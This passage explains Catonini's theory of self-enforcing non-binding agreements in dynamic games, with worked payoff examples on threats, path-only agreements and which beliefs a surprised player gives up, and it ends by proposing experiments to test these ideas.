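In Catonini's main example, Ann chooses N or S while Bob chooses W or E. The pair N and W gives each of them 3, S and E gives each of them 2, and S and W gives both nothing. After N and E they play a second game, in which Ann picks the row:

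| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

The only equilibrium of the second game is for both players to toss a fair coin, which gives Bob 3.5 on average. If both expect this, Bob won't choose W, which gives him only 3, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium has them play S and E.

They can do better by agreeing on N and W, with Ann threatening to play U if Bob chooses E. If Bob believes her, he expects at most 2 from E, so he chooses W. If he chooses E anyway, Ann concludes that he did not believe the threat. He may have expected her to play D and now plan to play L, in which case U is her best reply. She can therefore carry out the threat, so the agreement is self-enforcing even though its outcome is not subgame perfect.

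Without the threat, an agreement on N and W is credible but not self-enforcing, because Bob may choose E, hoping that Ann will play D. An agreement on S and E needs no threat. If Ann chose N, Bob would infer that she was hoping for the payoff of 3 from D and R, since U could not have made N worthwhile. He would answer with L, so she stays with S.

Catonini proves that in two-player games, some self-enforcing agreement leads to a given outcome, and to no other, exactly when that outcome comes from a Nash equilibrium in which both strategies survive strong rationalizability and each player would do strictly worse by leaving the equilibrium path. The players need only agree on the equilibrium strategies; they don't have to say what they would do after breaking their own promises.

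Subgame perfection is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. It assumes that players settle on an equilibrium of the remaining game after a deviation, even though the deviation suggests somebody expected something else. It also accepts the equilibrium in which Ann takes Out, worth 3, for fear of S, while the selective procedure rejects that equilibrium. Still, Catonini reports that every game has a subgame perfect equilibrium, possibly with randomization, whose outcomes the selective procedure yields under some restriction.

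If surprised players keep believing in the agreement instead, the characterization for two players is the same except that the strategies need only survive round 1. More outcomes then qualify, including Out at 3 and Ann's decision not to bribe Bob. Catonini also shows that, in games where everyone sees all past moves, a full agreement on a subgame perfect equilibrium is self-enforcing if each player would strictly lose by leaving its path.

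### Why it can pay to leave things unsaid

When players agree on a full strategy profile, each also promises what she will do after she has broken the agreement, and the others have little reason to rely on that promise. Including it can even ruin an agreement that would work without it.

Catonini's example is an incumbent firm that wants to keep a rival out. Each firm can use a technology with a fixed cost and no cost per unit, or one that costs 48 per unit. Reasoning about rationality alone narrows the incumbent's price to between 36 and 42 under the first technology and between 54 and 60 under the second. Suppose entry is profitable only if the rival expects the incumbent to charge at least 41. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the incumbent would charge 40 and the rival 56 if the rival entered, so the rival stays out. This equilibrium is not credible as a full agreement, because a rival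 that found entry worthwhile would charge either between 36 and 42 or at least 56.5, not the agreed 56.

The incumbent can instead announce only that it will use the fixed-cost technology. A rival that believes this expects a price of at most 42. It might still enter if it expects a price between 41 and 42, and would then charge between 56.5 and 57. The incumbent's best reply to such a rival is a price between 40.25 and 40.5, which makes entry unprofitable, so the rival stays out. The vaguer announcement lets the incumbent infer something from entry about the price the rival expects. If the incumbent had announced a price of exactly 40, a rival that believed the announcement would stay out. The incumbent could then infer from entry only that the rival did not believe it, and prices in both ranges would again be reasonable replies.

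With more players, an agreement can require some of them to stay silent about their plans. Suppose Dave, an arms dealer, can stir up a conflict between Ann and Bob. If he does, Ann and Bob each decide whether to arm, while Cleo simultaneously decides whether to intervene, which would make Dave regret starting the conflict. Cleo benefits from intervening only if exactly one of Ann and Bob arms. An agreement specifying which one would fail, because the other would rather arm too than face an armed neighbour, even with Cleo's protection. If Ann and Bob say nothing about their plans, Cleo can believe that only one of them will arm, so her threat to intervene is credible and Dave leaves them alone.

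People may also have social reasons to agree only on a path. Catonini (2011), in *Non-binding agreements in dynamic games with complete information*, notes that discussing punishments may signal distrust, and that players may refuse to plan any cooperation with someone who has already broken an agreement. Another advantage of a path agreement is that its predicted outcomes do not depend on which belief a surprised player gives up. But it leaves out threats, and the agreement on N and W needs a threat.

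### Trusting the path but not the threat

A player who breaks an agreement may have trusted part of it. In another of Catonini's examples, Ann and Bob play the following game twice.

| | Work | Free-ride |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Free-ride | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Bob agree that only Bob works in the first period and only Ann in the second, which gives each of them 4 in total. Ann then surprises Bob by working in the first period. If he thinks she didn't expect him to work, he can suppose that she will work again, and he free-rides in the second period as agreed. She gets 3 in total, less than if she had kept the agreement.

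But Bob may think that Ann trusted him to work in the first period. In that case she knowingly gave up 1 by deviating, which makes sense only if she hopes to free-ride on him in the second. His best reply is to work, so she gets 5 and the agreement collapses. Bob first gives up the belief that Ann expected him to carry on as agreed after her deviation. He gives higher priority to the belief that she trusted him to stay on the path, and the highest to the belief that she is rational.

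Catonini builds this order into a procedure that first applies belief in the path and then belief in the rest of the agreement. Fewer outcomes are self-enforcing under this procedure than when players give priority to rationality alone. The procedure also captures some of the reasoning behind strategic stability, a demanding refinement of equilibrium that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986.

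The order in which a surprised player drops beliefs can make a generous promise less credible than a modest one. In a three-player game from Catonini's 2018 paper, Cleo can stay out and let Ann and Bob coordinate on one of two outcomes, worth 4 or 3.6 to her. If she goes in, she chooses whether they play a game that rewards them for matching each other's choices or one that rewards them for choosing differently. They threaten to match in a way that is bad for her in both games.

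To keep Cleo on the path, Ann and Bob have to promise her less than 4. If they promise her 4, she could gain from leaving the path only in the second game, since she can get at most 3.9 in the first. If she left, Ann and Bob would therefore know that they were in the second game, where matching hurts them, so their threat to match fails. If they promise her 3.6, she might have left for the 3.9, so they can believe that they are in the first game and match as threatened.

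### Which belief to give up

The case for keeping the restriction is strongest when Δ describes a convention or a shared history, as Battigalli and Friedenberg intend, because one person's strange move is weak evidence against a convention that a whole society follows.

Catonini argues for keeping the belief in rationality when the agreement is cheap talk. People seldom make important economic decisions by mistake, so a deviation more plausibly shows that somebody did not believe the agreement, which is only words. He adds that giving up the belief in rationality wastes information. After an entry that no rational player who believed the agreement would have made, reasoning about rationality might still determine the prices two competing firms will charge, but strong Δ-rationalizability no longer uses that reasoning there. He also suggests extending the approach to public news. If a trader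 acts against news that everyone is supposed to rely on, others will probably suspect that she knows something they don't, rather than that she is irrational.

These arguments hardly conflict, because they are about different situations. Conventions and known odds suit strong Δ-rationalizability, while announcements and one-off deals suit the selective version. Priority to the path suits partners who have reason to trust each other to keep a deal until somebody breaks it. A long-standing agreement between firms is harder to classify, because it may have started as talk and become a convention.

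The same question arises for assumptions other than agreements. De Vito points out that prudent rationalizability gives priority to caution. A player who sees a move that fits no prudently rationalizable strategy still believes that the opponent is cautious but stops believing that the opponent's strategy is strongly rationalizable.

Experiments with communication before play could show which belief people give up, though the outcome alone often won't reveal it. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes a similar difficulty in a game where forward and backward induction both predict that the first player ends the game at once, and differ only on how the second player would respond if the first player continued. With Out worth 3, an experimenter could let Bob announce S and ask him, before he learns Ann's choice, what he would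 do if she went in. If he chose B, that would suggest he thinks Ann is rational but didn't believe him. Choosing S would be less informative, because it is his best reply unless he is at least five-sixths sure that she plans to play B, and because he may simply dislike breaking his word.

To reduce that last problem, the experimenter could have a computer recommend S to both players instead. Another group could be told that nearly all earlier participants in Bob's role had chosen S after In. If Catonini's distinction is right, Bobs should switch to B more often after an announcement or recommendation than after learning how earlier participants played. The version with Out worth 0.5 would be a control, since both procedures predict that the players meet at S there. If the announcement had no effect even in that game, participants probably do not believe such messages, and the experimenter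 could learn little about priorities from their choices in the other game.
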